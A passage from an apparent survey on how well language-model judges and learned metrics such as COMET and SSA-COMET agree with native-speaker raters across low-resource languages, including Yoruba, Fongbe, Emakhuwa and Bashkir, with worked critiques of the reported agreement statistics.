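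Specialist topics narrow the choice of raters further. To judge a Yoruba answer about tax, a rater has to understand both the language and the subject. Checking a translation against its source requires knowing both languages, and *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) notes that bilingual evaluators are scarce, especially for less common pairs. People who know only the target language can compare the translation with a human one, but only if a good one exists.

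Researchers sometimes settle for raters who know the language but lack clinical expertise. In a pilot for *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024), which translates vocabulary about suicide, the raters were native speakers with no medical or psychological training. They can tell whether a phrase sounds natural, but probably not whether a clinician should use it.

Finding experts may not be enough either. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two experts per language rated 300 medical translations on a five-point scale. Their accuracy scores fell in the same band (1–2, 3 or 4–5) for every Swahili translation but for only 53% of the Yoruba ones. The Yoruba translations also scored lower, averaging 3.74 against 4.41, so more of them were probably near the border between two bands. Whatever the cause, two experts were too few to determine how accurate many of the Yoruba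 translations were.

Privacy rules can exclude willing and qualified raters, as Hashemi and colleagues found when they looked for real conversations about enterprise software. The problem could be worse in a small language community, where a rater might recognise a customer from the details of a complaint even after the firm has removed her name.

Communities may also want a say in how others use their language. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, describes licences and principles that let speakers keep control of their data, such as the Māori idea of guardianship, *kaitiakitanga*. He supports them because projects have taken people's language and labour and given little back, but he accepts that such arrangements take time to set up. His evidence comes mostly from Africa.

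### When the automatic evaluator doesn't know the language either

An automatic evaluator may not make up for missing raters, because a shortage of raters and a shortage of good evaluators can have the same cause. A language with little written text gives a model little to learn from, though the model can still return a score from 1 to 5 for a text it barely understands. Njifenjou reports that English makes up 44.5% of Common Crawl and Yoruba 0.0008%, a ratio of more than 50,000 to 1. Marivate reports that GPT-4o averaged only 59% across 64 African languages on the AfroBench benchmark.

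Failures can be easier to see in smaller metrics. COMET and BERTScore usually encode text with XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe. Adjovi and colleagues used COMET and the word-matching metric BLEU to score four models on 2,500 sentences per language.

| | BLEU, Fongbe | COMET, Fongbe | BLEU, Hausa | COMET, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 0.356 | 13.51 | 0.584 |
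| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 0.365 | 15.75 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 0.375 | 14.19 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.432 | 2.20 | 0.450 |

COMET ranked the models in the same order as BLEU in Hausa, but in the reverse order in Fongbe. Native speakers put Gemini first, which supports BLEU's ranking, although they did not rate Qwen.

An encoder trained on a language may still be unable to assess text in it. Adjovi and colleagues found that XLM-RoBERTa gave different sentences nearly identical representations in Hausa, which was in its training data, as well as in Fongbe (similarity above 0.99, where 0.5 to 0.7 is typical). BLEU needs good references, but those the researchers inspected included a line of Chinese presented as Fongbe and strings of corrupted characters.

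### What published studies check

To see how often researchers check their judges, the survey searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, as it stood on November 14, 2025. Of 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned language models as judges, 49 also contained a word such as "low-resource" or "multilingual". The survey team read those 49 and kept the 33 that used a language model to evaluate texts.

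Nineteen of the 33 papers include at least one low-resource language, but such languages make up at least half of the languages in only eight. Six of those eight deal mainly with South Asian languages, and the other two with Yoruba and Romanian. No paper includes an Indigenous American or Pacific language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages included are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. Marivate estimates that language benchmarks of any kind, not just those for judges, cover fewer than 25 of the more than 1,000 Indigenous languages of the Americas.

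Twenty-three papers compare the judge with people or an answer key in at least one language. The survey's notes on individual papers contradict its conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English only.

| How the paper checked its judge | All 33 papers | The 19 with a low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Against people or an answer key, in every language | 15 | 10 |
| The same, in some of the languages | 3 | 3 |
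| The same, in English only | 2 | 0 |
| The same, languages not stated | 3 | 2 |
| Only for consistency | 2 | 1 |
| No check | 8 | 3 |

Only two papers checked in English alone. Papers with a low-resource language were, if anything, more likely than the others to check every language they used (10 of 19, against 5 of 14). These numbers are small and probably reflect who writes such papers. A team that studies Telugu or Bengali is likely to know people who speak it, and a team that can't find any speakers may never publish. Several of the papers also score translations, for which human ratings often already exist. The many languages that appear in no paper, and the 18 papers that don't show a check in every language they used, are stronger evidence of a problem.

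The search would have missed papers that named their language in the title but used none of the keywords, papers published elsewhere, and papers without an English abstract. The classification dates from 2020 and may understate how much data some languages have today. The snapshot also predates TukaBench, for which people checked a judge's labels in six African languages.

### From an English check to an Arabic score

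A result from one language can end up supporting claims about another, as one case in the survey shows. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated MT-Bench into Arabic and had GPT-4 score models' answers. As evidence that the scores were trustworthy, they cited GPT-4's agreement with people on the English MT-Bench, which was about 85%. They also grouped GPT-4's verdicts by score, asked GPT-4 to summarise its own explanations, and found them reasonably consistent, but they did not compare any of the Arabic verdicts with human judgments.

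The 85% carries over only if GPT-4 judges good and bad answers in Arabic as it does in English, and this wasn't checked. Consistency can't replace that check, because a judge that passed every fluent but wrong answer would also be consistent. Arabic is in the highest resource class, so a shortage of speakers probably doesn't explain the omission. Duwal and colleagues (2025) had even less support for using GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text. They cited evidence that such models can handle many languages, which is weak evidence of how well they evaluate text in any one of them.

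*M-GATE* (2026) used English speakers to check a judge panel's scores for other languages. Models translate English sentences into another language and back, and the judges compare the result with the original. Three professional linguists, all native English speakers, rated 300 of these pairs, covering 12 languages, without seeing the intermediate translations. They could test whether the judges compare English sentences well. But if a model wrote bad Swahili and still translated it back into the right English, neither the judges nor the linguists would notice.

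The survey recommends checking a judge in each language where it will be used, with people rating at least a small sample. It also recommends reporting the uncertainty for each language, along with who the raters were, what they knew and how they were paid. Cultural and specialist knowledge need separate checks, because a judge can be fluent in a language and still misread a local custom or a legal term. A small check with three raters per language, as in TukaBench, is realistic for many of the languages that the surveyed papers left out.

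For languages where the judge is weak, the survey advises also using older metrics such as chrF, which can reveal that an answer is in the wrong variety of a language. That works for translation, but a customer's conversation usually has no reference answer to compare with. If a firm can find only one or two raters, Marivate suggests giving them the texts whose ratings would best separate good systems from bad ones. But choosing those texts requires an initial set of ratings, which the languages with the fewest raters are the least likely to have.

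## Comparisons with native speakers' ratings

A firm that can find people who read its customers' language can have them rate some of the same conversations as its judge. Studies of this kind cover more than 30 languages. Some judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, while others give scores almost unrelated to people's ratings.

### GPT-4's generous scores

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) was the first such comparison across several languages. It used more than 7,300 texts, such as summaries and one-page documents, that a GPT-4 writing application had produced in nine languages. Three people rated each text, mostly from 0 to 2, on points such as whether it sounded right to a native speaker and whether it followed the instructions. GPT-4 then rated the same texts.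 The table gives agreement as a weighted F1 score, where 1 means identical ratings.

| | Raters with one another | GPT-4 with the raters' majority |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Portuguese | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Czech | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.78 |

GPT-4 gave most texts a 2, even when people disagreed or gave lower scores. For Portuguese and Chinese, raters disagreed in 26% of cases, and in those cases GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1. More detailed instructions may have lowered its scores slightly, but they also slightly reduced its agreement with people.

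Hada and colleagues conclude that the bias is most evident in languages with a non-Latin script, such as Japanese, and in lower-resource languages, such as Czech. But Czech is in the second-highest of the six resource classes, so the study doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done in Yoruba.

The lower agreement in Japanese also has two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have handled Japanese less well, or the Japanese texts may have been worse. A judge that gives nearly everything a 2 will agree with people less often when the texts are worse, however well it handles the language. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that people rated most of the texts highly and that the study can't tell how much of the agreement comes from GPT-4's tendency to give high scores. Either way, a firm that relied on GPT-4's scores would have overestimated its product most in the languages where people rated it lowest.

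*PARIKSHA*, from 2024, tested GPT-4 as an evaluator in languages with less data. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages, ten about local culture, five about health and five about finance. Three native speakers then compared pairs of models' answers, 21,690 pairs in all. They also scored 2,880 single answers for invented facts, language quality and how well each answer did the task. GPT-4 did the same with similar instructions. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

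| | Raters with one another | GPT-4 with the raters' combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pairs, culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairs, all questions | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Single answers, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Single answers, culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Single answers, all questions | 0.49 | 0.31 |

GPT-4 came close to the raters when judging pairs of answers but fell well behind when judging single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. The true gaps are probably wider than the table suggests, because the majority judgment of three people is less erratic than one person's. A fourth rater would therefore normally agree with the majority more than individual raters agree with one another.

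People, too, found the single answers harder to judge. Raters had to search the web to check for invented facts, whereas GPT-4 apparently relied on its memory. It missed many of them and generally gave higher scores than people did. When people judged that both answers in a pair contained invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the raters.

The amount of digital text in a language doesn't fully explain where GPT-4 agreed poorly with the raters. Bengali has far more text than Gujarati, yet GPT-4's ranking of models, based on pairwise comparisons, matched the raters' ranking less well in Bengali (Kendall's τ of 0.66) than in Gujarati (0.85). In Marathi, GPT-4 agreed poorly with people on individual pairs, but the two rankings still matched well (0.82), probably because errors on single pairs partly cancelled out over more than a thousand comparisons.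 A firm could therefore use such a judge to choose between assistants even if it couldn't trust its verdict on any one conversation. The firm would have to leave out assistants built on the judge's own model, because GPT-4 ranked itself an average of 1.4 places higher than people did.

### A newer judge in ten Asian regions

Newer judges can do better. For *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic dialogues in which a user from one of ten East and Southeast Asian regions asks for practical help. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father wants advice on negotiating with a hotel over space for a wedding tea ceremony. GPT-5 mini played the users and judged the dialogues. To check its scores, the researchers recruited 42 raters whose region and language matched the dialogues. Three raters scored each of 1,250 dialogues from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness,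 harmlessness and how typical the situation was.

The judge's score was within one point of the three raters' average 90.1% of the time, while pairs of raters were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. On average, the judge's score differed from the raters' average by 0.58 points, and two raters' scores differed by 0.73.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the judge's scores are compared with the average of three people's, while each rater's are compared with one other person's. Suppose, for example, that all the dialogues are equally good and that each rater gives a 3 with probability 20%, a 4 with 50% and a 5 with 30%. Two raters are then within one point of each other 88% of the time and 0.74 points apart on average, almost exactly the figures that Tan and colleagues report. A fourth rater of the same kind would be only 0.65 points, on average, from the mean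 of the other three, so the comparison favours the judge on this measure. It works against the judge on the headline measure, because the fourth rater would be within one point of that mean only 84% of the time. A score of 3, for instance, is more than one point from a mean of 4.33.

However, in this example, a judge that gave every dialogue a 4 would always be within one point of the average, although it couldn't tell one dialogue from another. GPT-5 mini does vary its scores, but the dialogues it actually scored contained few bad answers. They came from runs in which the assistant could see the user's hidden circumstances and the criteria for a good answer, and GPT-5 mini's scores for such runs averaged about 4.1. The 90.1% therefore shows that its scores were roughly at the right level. A correlation with the raters' scores would be better evidence that it can separate good dialogues from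 bad ones.

Tan and colleagues break the results down by region.

| | Pairs of raters within one point | Judge within one point of the raters' average | Judge's average score minus the raters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 81.0% | 93.4% | −0.20 |
| China | 81.5% | 88.8% | −0.30 |
| Singapore | 83.8% | 85.7% | −0.07 |
| Thailand | 85.8% | 92.1% | −0.21 |
| Malaysia | 86.9% | 89.4% | +0.04 |
| Japan | 89.7% | 91.3% | +0.09 |
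| South Korea | 91.2% | 90.1% | −0.29 |
| Brunei | 91.3% | 90.2% | −0.03 |
| Vietnam | 92.7% | 90.6% | −0.45 |
| Indonesia | 93.0% | 93.2% | −0.09 |

The Philippines, China and Thailand account for nearly all of the judge's advantage over pairs of raters. The judge's agreement rate was above 90% in two of the three, but raters there agreed with one another less than in most other regions. In South Korea, Brunei and Vietnam, where raters agreed most of the time, the judge's rate was slightly lower than theirs.

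Each regional figure combines results from more than one language. The dialogues for every region were partly in English, which apparently makes up about two fifths of the total, and those for Singapore also include Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. The judge could therefore be noticeably weaker in Tamil without the regional figures showing it. None of the languages listed has as little digital text as Fongbe.

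The last column matters most to a firm that compares its markets. If people in Vietnam and Japan were equally satisfied with an assistant, the judge would still score it about half a point lower in Vietnam. For comparison, the 18 assistants that Tan and colleagues tested ranged from 3.25 to 4.28 on their main quality score. The firm would need some ratings from each region to correct the judge's scores separately.

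The good result also came from only one model. On the same ratings, the second-best of 11 judges, Qwen 3.6 Flash, was within one point 83.0% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.20, was within one point 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model from the same company as GPT-5 mini, reached only 65.6%. It scored dialogues 0.76 points lower than people did on average, which probably explains much of its error, and calibration could correct that. But GPT-4's scores had to be lowered, so applying the same correction to GPT-5.4 mini would make its scores less accurate.

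### Moving translation metrics to African languages

Translation allows a more direct test of transfer, because some metrics were trained on ratings in one set of languages and then used in others. COMET was trained on WMT ratings, mostly of European languages. AfriCOMET was also trained on non-African WMT ratings, but its encoder (the language model that turns text into numbers) was trained on African text. Its accuracy in African languages therefore shows how well a metric can do in a language for which it had no training ratings.

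AfriCOMET's developers tested it on 13 African languages, with only about 100 to 200 ratings per language pair, all for translations from one system. A later analysis found it unreliable for languages such as Twi. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected SSA-MTE, a set of more than 63,000 ratings of translated news in 13 African language pairs. Up to six systems translated each sentence. For each language pair, two bilingual native speakers with university degrees marked errors and scored from 0 to 100 how well each translation kept the meaning. The researchers trained a new metric, SSA-COMET, on most of the ratings and tested it on other articles in ten languages.

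COMET's encoder was trained on only two of the ten test languages, Amharic and Hausa. The first AfriCOMET's encoder was also trained on Kinyarwanda and Yoruba. The second AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET share an encoder that was trained on those four languages plus Kikuyu, Luo, Twi, Ewe and Wolof. None of the encoders was trained on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. The table shows Li and colleagues' Spearman correlations, averaged over these groups of languages.

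| | Amharic, Hausa | Kinyarwanda, Yoruba | Kikuyu, Luo, Twi, Ewe, Wolof | Emakhuwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ (shared characters and words) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| COMET-22 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| AfriCOMET 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with five examples | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
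| The two raters with each other | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Each of the four learned metrics beat chrF++ on average in the languages its encoder was trained on and lost to it in the others. With the broader encoder, AfriCOMET's correlation rose by 0.10 in the five newly covered languages and hardly changed in the four that the old encoder already covered. Neither version was trained on ratings for African languages. So a learned metric can transfer to a language without ratings, provided its encoder was trained on enough text in that language. Gaps in encoder coverage may also have contributed to COMET-22's poor results at WMT in 2025.

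The results for chrF++ are probably too favourable because, before testing, Li and colleagues removed ratings that disagreed strongly with chrF scores, such as very high ratings for translations with very low scores. Some of those ratings were probably mistakes, but others may have been correct ratings of good translations worded differently from the reference.

SSA-COMET uses the same encoder as AfriCOMET 1.1 but was trained on about 50,000 additional ratings from 12 African languages. In the nine test languages with added ratings, the average correlation rose from 0.57 for AfriCOMET to 0.66 for SSA-COMET. Wolof gained the most, rising from 0.52 to 0.73. Emakhuwa had no added ratings but gained 0.09, the same as the average for the other nine, so ratings in other African languages evidently helped. In a simpler version of the metric, however, Emakhuwa gained only 0.04, compared with 0.10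 for the other nine.

SSA-COMET was still much worse in Emakhuwa than in any other language. The two raters agreed with each other better in Emakhuwa (0.58) than in Yoruba or Hausa, so rater disagreement doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues attribute it to the encoder. The lack of Emakhuwa ratings is a less likely cause, because AfriCOMET 1.1 had no ratings for any of the ten languages and still averaged 0.57 in the other nine, compared with 0.24 in Emakhuwa. The Emakhuwa sentences were also translated from Portuguese instead of English or French, which may have made some difference.

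Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better in Emakhuwa, with a correlation of 0.49. Its prompt included five rated translations in each language, one from each fifth of the range of scores. Li and colleagues report that language models did significantly worse without such examples. Hada and colleagues found that examples made no clear difference to GPT-4, but they tested it in languages it already handled well, and most of the texts deserved the top score. In practice, someone may have to rate more than five texts to find both very good and very bad ones to use as examples.

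Gemini's advantage over SSA-COMET in Emakhuwa grows when there is no reference translation, which is closer to how a firm would score customer conversations. Without references, SSA-COMET's correlation in Emakhuwa fell to 0.24, while Gemini's was still 0.48. Across the ten languages, Gemini averaged 0.60 and SSA-COMET 0.58.

Other prompted judges were much less accurate. Even with references and five examples, GPT-4o averaged 0.51 across the ten languages, hardly better than chrF++ at 0.49. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four open-weight judges on SSA-MTE. Correlations varied with the judge and the prompt, from 0.22 for Aya, a model designed for many languages, to 0.46 for Gemma, both with the same prompting strategy.

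In most of the ten languages, the best metrics agreed with raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But Li and colleagues chose the test languages partly by how well raters agreed, leaving out Igbo, Lingala and Zulu because the two raters' scores correlated too weakly (only 0.11 for Zulu). Translations into Zulu were generally good, so the raters may have had few clear differences in quality to agree on. The favourable results don't extend to languages or systems where such differences are few.

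The ratings were fairly cheap. Each rater received about $590 for 3,300 ratings, so two raters cost roughly $1,200 per language, plus about $700 for the reference translations. A conversation takes longer to rate than a sentence, but a firm would need far fewer ratings to check a judge than Li and colleagues needed to train a metric.

Even a metric fitted to the right languages may be used on a kind of text it wasn't fitted to. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) uses SSA-COMET as its main metric for translations of scientific texts into African languages, although SSA-COMET's ratings for African languages all come from news. Fine-tuned metrics can lose much of their advantage in a new domain, as they did on medical text in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment. *AfriScience-MT* also reports chrF, which can help reveal translations that are fluent but unfaithful to the source.

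### Judges trained for many languages

Developers can also fine-tune a language model to judge text in many languages, but few researchers use such models yet. Of the 33 papers in the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...*, seven used a model specialised for judging or for the subject, and only one of those used Hercule, a judge built for multilingual evaluation.

Such a judge is useful in a new language only if what it learned in other languages carries over. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an evaluator on data in one language usually improved its evaluations in all the languages tested. But an evaluator trained on a particular language was not necessarily better in that language than one trained on another.

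This suggests that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to judge, such as how to apply a rubric and use the scale, and adds little to its knowledge of the language. SSA-COMET fits this explanation, since ratings in other languages improved its scores for Emakhuwa but couldn't make up for an encoder that hadn't been trained on the language. If so, a firm without Yoruba ratings could still benefit from training its judge on English ones, as long as the judge already handles Yoruba well. The same study found that larger models' ratings agreed with people's more closely than smaller models' did in almost every language, but even LLM-based evaluators had clear limitations in low-resource languages.

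*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) used three small judges to score texts that language models wrote in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. One of the judges, M-Prometheus-7B, was trained to judge text in many languages, though probably not Bashkir. Three native speakers rated 100 of the texts and agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) between 0.69 and 0.77 on each of three criteria. The judges' combined scores correlated at 0.46 with the speakers' ratings of grammar, but at only 0.16 with their ratings of language correctness. With 100 texts, the second figure is not statistically different from zero.

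A judge with little knowledge of Bashkir might, for instance, overlook words from Tatar, a closely related language. But the study pooled the three judges' results, so M-Prometheus may have done better or worse than the other two. All three are small by current standards, and a model as large as Gemini might do much better, as Gemini did in Emakhuwa.

### Weak language or weak cultural knowledge

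A judge can fail in a new market because it processes the language poorly or lacks information about local customs. A firm can explain the customs in the prompt, but a prompt can't make up for poor processing of a language such as Yoruba.

*PARIKSHA* helps separate the effect of poor language knowledge from that of poor local knowledge, because the same raters and judge assessed health, finance and cultural questions in the same languages. On single answers about health and finance, GPT-4's kappa with the raters was 0.12 below the raters' agreement with one another. Poor knowledge of the languages may explain much of this gap, and missed factual errors could explain some of it. On cultural questions, the gap was 0.23. The language alone can't explain the extra 0.11, so it probably reflects what GPT-4 didn't know about local life. However, cultural questions may also have produced a different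 mix of good and bad answers, which affects kappa. When GPT-4 compared two answers, the gap grew only from 0.02 on health and finance to 0.06 on cultural questions, perhaps because the better answer is often recognisable without local knowledge.

*M-GATE* tests knowledge of a language separately from knowledge of its culture. For each of 30 languages, professional linguists wrote sentences testing grammar points absent from English, and more than 50 models classified each sentence as correct or incorrect. The best model's Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, was only 0.36. The linguists had kept the sentences that leading models found hardest, so the models would do better on ordinary text. Still, most of the models' mistakes were accepting faulty sentences. A judge with this weakness would score badly written answers too highly, and the *PARIKSHA* researchers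 saw GPT-4 miss grammatical mistakes in Indian languages.

In *M-GATE*'s translation test, where the judges compare only English texts, their agreement with linguists was no weaker for low-resource languages than for others. One would expect this if the judges' main difficulty is reading low-resource languages.

Tan and colleagues gave their judge a list of relevant taboos and a description of a good answer with each dialogue, so it didn't have to know the customs itself. A judge that received only the transcript might agree less with local raters. Even with the list, Tan and colleagues' judge rated harmlessness 0.17 points higher than people did, although it was stricter than they were on most other qualities.

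A list of taboos can also make a judge too rigid. In one dialogue, a Christian woman in Malaysian Borneo wanted to repay a neighbour who had brought tuak, an alcoholic drink, to dinner. The assistant suggested giving a small jar of tuak in return. The judge gave this the lowest score for harmlessness because its list included serving alcohol to Muslim guests. Someone who knew the village might have inferred from the neighbour's gift that the neighbour probably drinks tuak.

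## Tests that hold the content fixed and change the language

A firm that can't find anyone to rate Yoruba conversations can still translate one of its English conversations into Yoruba and run its judge on both versions. If the translation is faithful, both versions should get the same score. If the judge instead gives the English version a 4 and the Yoruba version a 2, at least one score is wrong, although the firm can't tell which.

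Let y be the score the conversation deserves, and let j_E and j_Y be the judge's scores for the English and Yoruba versions. Then

|j_E − j_Y| ≤ |j_E − y| + |j_Y − y|,

so the judge's two errors add up to at least the gap between its scores, here 2 points. The same applies to pass/fail verdicts. If the judge's verdicts differ between the two languages for 20% of conversations, its error rates in those languages add up to at least 20%.

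A gap between languages proves that the judge has made an error, but the inequality sets no upper limit on the errors, so the absence of a gap doesn't show that the judge is accurate. Suppose the assistant politely promises a refund that the company won't pay, and the judge gives the conversation a 4 in both languages because it rewards politeness. A rater who knows the refund policy would give it a 1. The gap is zero, but both scores are 3 points too high.

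### Correct answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on parallel texts in 25 languages. The texts were answers to questions about a passage, solutions to school mathematics problems, translations, summaries and next lines of dialogue. The judges accepted or rejected each text, and in a second run graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu treated a judge's verdicts in each language as coming from a separate rater, and measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa.

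The paper reports an average kappa of about 0.3 and concludes that language models aren't yet reliable multilingual judges. But the individual kappas it lists average 0.24 for accept-or-reject verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o, the most consistent of the five judges, averaged 0.29 over both.

These low values partly reflect the choice of texts. Fu and Liu had trouble finding parallel wrong answers, so every text was a reference answer that the judge should have accepted. If a judge accepts nearly everything, its verdicts in two languages will nearly always match by chance, which kappa discounts. For a judge that accepts a share a of the texts and has a kappa of κ, the expected agreement between two randomly chosen languages is

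a² + (1 − a)² + κ · 2a(1 − a).

The table applies this formula to four of Fu and Liu's results.

| Judge | Texts | Share accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Implied agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Answers about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Translations | 92.4% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Answers about a passage | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

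GPT-4o's kappa on summaries was the highest in the study, yet its verdicts on summaries differed between languages about five times as often as GPT-3.5's verdicts on answers about a passage. GPT-4o also rejected a third of the reference summaries, often the same ones in several languages. Some of the rejected summaries may be poor, but if they are as good as Fu and Liu assume, GPT-4o was consistently wrong about them.

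The inconsistency isn't only a side effect of kappa, since Llama 3.3's verdicts on the same correct answer differed between two languages 31% of the time. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, a larger study that also used mostly reference texts, does show the side effect, with kappa falling towards zero despite substantial raw agreement. Raw agreement can mislead in the opposite direction, because judges that label almost everything safe agree with one another most of the time even if they can't reliably recognise unsafe answers (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026).

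Fu and Liu found the lowest consistency in languages they call low-resource, including Telugu and Arabic, although the six-class scheme puts Arabic in the highest class. On the mathematics problems, the kappa between Llama 3.3's English and Telugu verdicts was 0.002, no better than chance. For answers about a passage, kappas between English verdicts and Spanish or German ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.61.

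Consistency, measured by kappa, showed no steady trend with model size across versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The multilingual Aya Expanse had about the same average kappa on accept-or-reject verdicts (0.27) as the largest Qwen, which is more than twice its size. But kappa depends heavily on how many texts a judge accepts, and only one of the five judges was a multilingual specialist, so this is weak evidence that scale and multilingual training don't help.

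As a remedy, Fu and Liu propose a majority vote among three open-weight judges. They compare the vote with the least consistent judge, which it usually beats, but it beats the most consistent one in only two of ten comparisons. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on answers about a passage, and by less on translations.

Differences between the texts could also explain some of the disagreement. In the translation task, the judge scores a separate translation of the same English source in each language, and a German translation may be better than a Japanese one.

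### Adding wrong answers

A test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers avoids the ceiling, and its answer key shows which verdict is wrong when two languages disagree. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) used 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. It paired each question once with the correct option and once with a wrong one, using the same options in every language. The three judges were GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev. Jev outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, and costs about a thirtieth as much as GPT-6.1.

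| | Correct verdicts | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

A leading model can therefore be almost perfectly consistent across languages, at least on exam questions, without being a good judge of conversation. GPT-6.1's ratings of chatbot replies in 47 language varieties had a Spearman correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings.

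Jev's average does not show how much its consistency varies between languages. Its verdicts in Albanian matched its English ones 96.8% of the time, but its verdicts in Yoruba matched only 77.5% of the time, although the dataset classes both languages as low-resource. By the inequality above, Jev's error rates in English and Yoruba must total at least 22.5%.

In the low-resource group, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English and wrong in the other language, while 1.4% were wrong in English and right in the other language. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev rejected in English but accepted in the other language. These made up 8.25% of all answers, or about one in six of the wrong answers. Qwen more often rejected correct answers that it had accepted in English. A firm that corrected its pass rate with English error rates would therefore tend to overestimate quality with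 Jev and underestimate it with Qwen.

Bad translations can't explain most of Jev's errors. GPT-6.1 judged the same translations, and the wrong answers it newly accepted in low-resource languages made up only 1.03% of all answers, so the translations evidently kept enough information for a better judge to reach the right verdict.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found similar leniency in reward models and prompted judges, using the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with fewer resources. The evaluators picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but with a single pass mark for all languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43% between languages. An evaluator can therefore rank answers well within each language and still let far more harmful answers through a safety filter in some languages than in others. The evaluators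 tended to give higher scores when they were less certain, but this didn't explain all of the difference between languages.

A judge can also improve by reconsidering verdicts that conflict across languages. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, had a judge translate each text into several languages and assess every version. If the verdicts conflicted, the judge received them back, along with its reasons, and decided again. On questions about cause and effect, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82.8% to 85.4%. Accuracy peaked at the third round and then fell, even though kappa, a measure of consistency, kept rising.

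However, Fu and Lu's kappas are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on a story-completion test in which about half the answers it judged were wrong. At that accuracy, its verdicts in two languages would have to agree at least 89% of the time, which implies a kappa of at least 0.78, but Fu and Lu report 0.29. They may have calculated kappa on whether each verdict was right instead of on the verdicts themselves, which would reintroduce the ceiling problem.

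### Support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) designed a test closer to the software firm's situation. They work at Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. They had six language models write synthetic support dialogues directly in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian rather than translate existing conversations, and drew the settings from the same lists for each language. One dialogue might be an eight-message chat in which a junior agent at a clothing shop helps a customer track a refund.

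GPT-5 mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal reason that if the ranking of the six models changes when only the language does, the judge is unreliable. They report that rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were fairly stable across languages, but rankings for coherence were almost uncorrelated, with a Kendall's τ near zero.

Their own average coherence scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, don't show such a breakdown.

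| | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Only the top two models change places between Estonian and Finnish. That is one of 15 pairs, so τ = (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87. In Hungarian, the top two tie and the bottom two change places, so its τ with either of the other languages is 0.83.

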